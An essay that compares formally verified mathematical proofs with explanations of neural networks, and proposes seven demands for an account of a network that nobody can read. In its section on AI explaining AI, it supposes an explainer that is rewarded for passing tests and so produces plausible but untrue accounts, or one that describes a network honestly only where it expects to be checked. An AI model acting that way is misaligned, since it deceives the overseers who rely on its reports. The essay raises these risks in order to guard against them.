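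Networks have an advantage over the weather, though, because people know every weight and can prove how far the simplified network is from the real one, as Wu and colleagues did for networks that combine permutations. Mathematicians also use approximations inside exact proofs if the errors can't make a false conclusion appear proved, as Hales did when he loosened his conditions on the positions of the balls.

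The looseness did not matter for Hales because he still eliminated every case. Proofs about networks usually leave some cases unsettled. A lower bound of 95.3 per cent on accuracy leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs unsettled, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. For a network this small, a program could run just the unsettled inputs, with about a twentieth of the computation needed to run them all. For a language model, approximation errors add up from layer to layer until the proof settles no cases, and no computer could run all the remaining inputs.

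Researchers therefore test most accounts on samples, whereas a kernel checks every step of a proof. If an account correctly predicts the network's behaviour on all of n random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of all inputs. After a million successes the limit is three in a million, but a model that handles a billion requests a day could still depart from its account 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the requests, and people who want to misuse a model choose unusual requests. Tests can mislead even on familiar inputs. The experiments that Wu and colleagues repeated seemed to support an explanation that did not fit the network.

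### Verdicts and uses

People may need a proof only to establish that a theorem is true, but they want an account of a network so that they can predict what it will do, repair its faults or change its behaviour.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians also want to know more than whether a theorem is true. As Enayat points out, a second proof of a known theorem can show that one of the theorem's conditions was unnecessary. And some people who ask about a network want only a yes-or-no answer, for example when they have to decide whether to release it.

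A better reply is that programs can use what people cannot read. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, Root.cz reported, people had used computers to verify some of the theorem's specific consequences for the distribution of primes. They needed only the theorem's statement. People can also repair a proof without fully understanding it, as a researcher on the hexagon project showed by adapting one.

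A program might similarly search an unreadable account for the cause of a fault and propose new weights. Someone would then have to check the altered network. Nobody has to understand the repair if the check is complete, but a sample of tests could miss a new fault that the repair caused. So how far people can use an account they don't understand depends mainly on how thoroughly they can check it.

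Predicting a network's answer to one input hardly requires an account, since anyone with the weights can run the network. An account is useful when it covers many inputs at once, or inputs nobody can try in advance.

### When an AI does the explaining

The Hindustan Times argues that using one computer to check another's work is not circular, because an AI model is fuzzy and statistical, while Lean's checker follows fixed rules literally. A bad argument may fool a model or a person, but not the checker, which compares symbols. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof that passes this check even if they don't trust its author at all.

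An AI that explains another AI has no such judge if people test its account only on samples. If its developers reward it for accounts that pass the tests, it will learn to produce accounts that pass, whether or not they are true, even if it has no intention to deceive. A system that wanted to hide something could describe the network correctly wherever it expected people to look.

Mathematicians already face a mild version of this problem. MeteoWeb reports that Holtz wrote her six-page note with help from ChatGPT, and three AI models helped Rubinstein with his guide. The kernels verified the Lean code, not these texts. This does little harm to Holtz's readers, who can check six pages themselves, but readers of the 1,687-page account depend more on the AI systems that helped write it.

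The best reply to this difference is the program by Wu and colleagues, whose guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, so people need to trust the explainer no more than they trust whoever wrote a Lean proof. But the method needs a bound that is better than 0, and nobody has one for large networks. Duede and Davey made a similar distinction between a system that provides a proof and one that only claims to have it.

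### Riemann or Pythagoras?

An unreadable account might be long because its author was clumsy, as with the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or because the facts have no shorter description, as may be true of the Pythagorean triples proof. It matters a great deal which kind of account a large network has, because people can expect to read the first kind eventually.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* compares AI models with other complex systems, in which countless weak connections join a huge number of parts and new behaviour appears at a certain scale. Adding complexity made AI models both more powerful and more opaque. If a model's behaviour depends on all those weak connections at once, a short account of it has to leave out something that matters.

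In the small networks, simple explanations made the proofs far shorter, but Gross and his colleagues suspect that the noise in the weights has no short explanation.

A language model probably contains both general rules, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and facts that follow from no rule, such as the birthdays of thousands of people. Dowek says there may be nothing to explain about the product of two arbitrary numbers, and a birthday is similar. A complete account of the model would have to list the birthdays, but nobody would need to read the whole list, because a person who wants one entry can look it up. The difficult part would be anything that is neither a rule nor a list, like the steps of a SAT certificate, which affect one another and mean nothing separately.

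Trying to shorten an account can show that it was longer than necessary, but a failed attempt is little evidence that it is as short as possible. The volunteers who trimmed the Riemann code by 8 per cent might have concluded that it was nearly as short as it could be, yet Sernau's shorter edition appeared a few days later. Shortening an account also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Techno-Science makes this point about Sernau's code, which is still not an argument written for mathematicians to study.

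The more useful test is whether the account breaks into parts whose statements people can read. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides that proof into fourteen components. It presents one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the theorem. Two kernels have separately checked that the estimate implies the hypothesis. A number theorist can read and use the estimate without following how the code proves it, and can see exactly which part of the proof is still obscure. The certificate for the Pythagorean triples also has a readable plan, but it has no informative intermediate statements below the level of the million cubes.

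An account of a network would be valuable in the same way if it contained statements such as "this part detects which language the text is in, and nothing else affects the choice of language". People could check each statement and rely on it, even if the reasons for it ran to millions of lines.

### What to demand of an account nobody can read

The proofs suggest the following demands. None of them requires anyone to read the account.

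1. **A claim that people can read.** It should specify the exact weights, the set of inputs and what the account guarantees about them. Ideally someone other than the account's author writes it first, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib.

2. **A check that works whoever wrote the account.** A false account should only be able to weaken the guarantee. If people can only test samples, they should choose the tests after the account is final and keep them from the system that wrote it.

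3. **Proof that the check can fail.** Szeider damaged his certificates in 13 ways to see whether Lean would still produce a theorem. Researchers should likewise try their tests on false accounts and on networks that the account does not fit. The experiments that Wu and colleagues repeated would have failed this demand.

4. **A figure for what is left over.** This means the share of inputs that the account doesn't settle, or the largest error it allows, together with some indication of where the unsettled inputs lie. "Explains most of the behaviour" is no use to someone who is worried about rare behaviour.

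5. **A list of assumptions.** Lean prints the axioms behind every theorem. For a network, the list should include any step that people accepted after sampling, and any difference between exact arithmetic and the rounding that a real computer does.

6. **A readable summary with a measured error.** Yu and Jia propose that every proof should have at least one shortened version that fits the reader's budget of time and effort and departs from the full proof by no more than the reader tolerates. They admit that nobody has a standard way to measure a departure in meaning between two proofs. Networks are easier in this respect, because a program can compare the summary's predictions with the network's outputs.

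7. **A copy that others can rerun.** Some SAT certificates no longer exist. The account should also come with a way of redoing it, because even a little further training changes the weights, and the guarantee covers only the old ones.

Gross and his colleagues come close to meeting all seven for networks with 8,320 weights. For a whole language model, nobody can yet meet the fourth with a useful proven figure, and the second can be met only in its weaker form, with hidden tests. Developers could meet the other five now.
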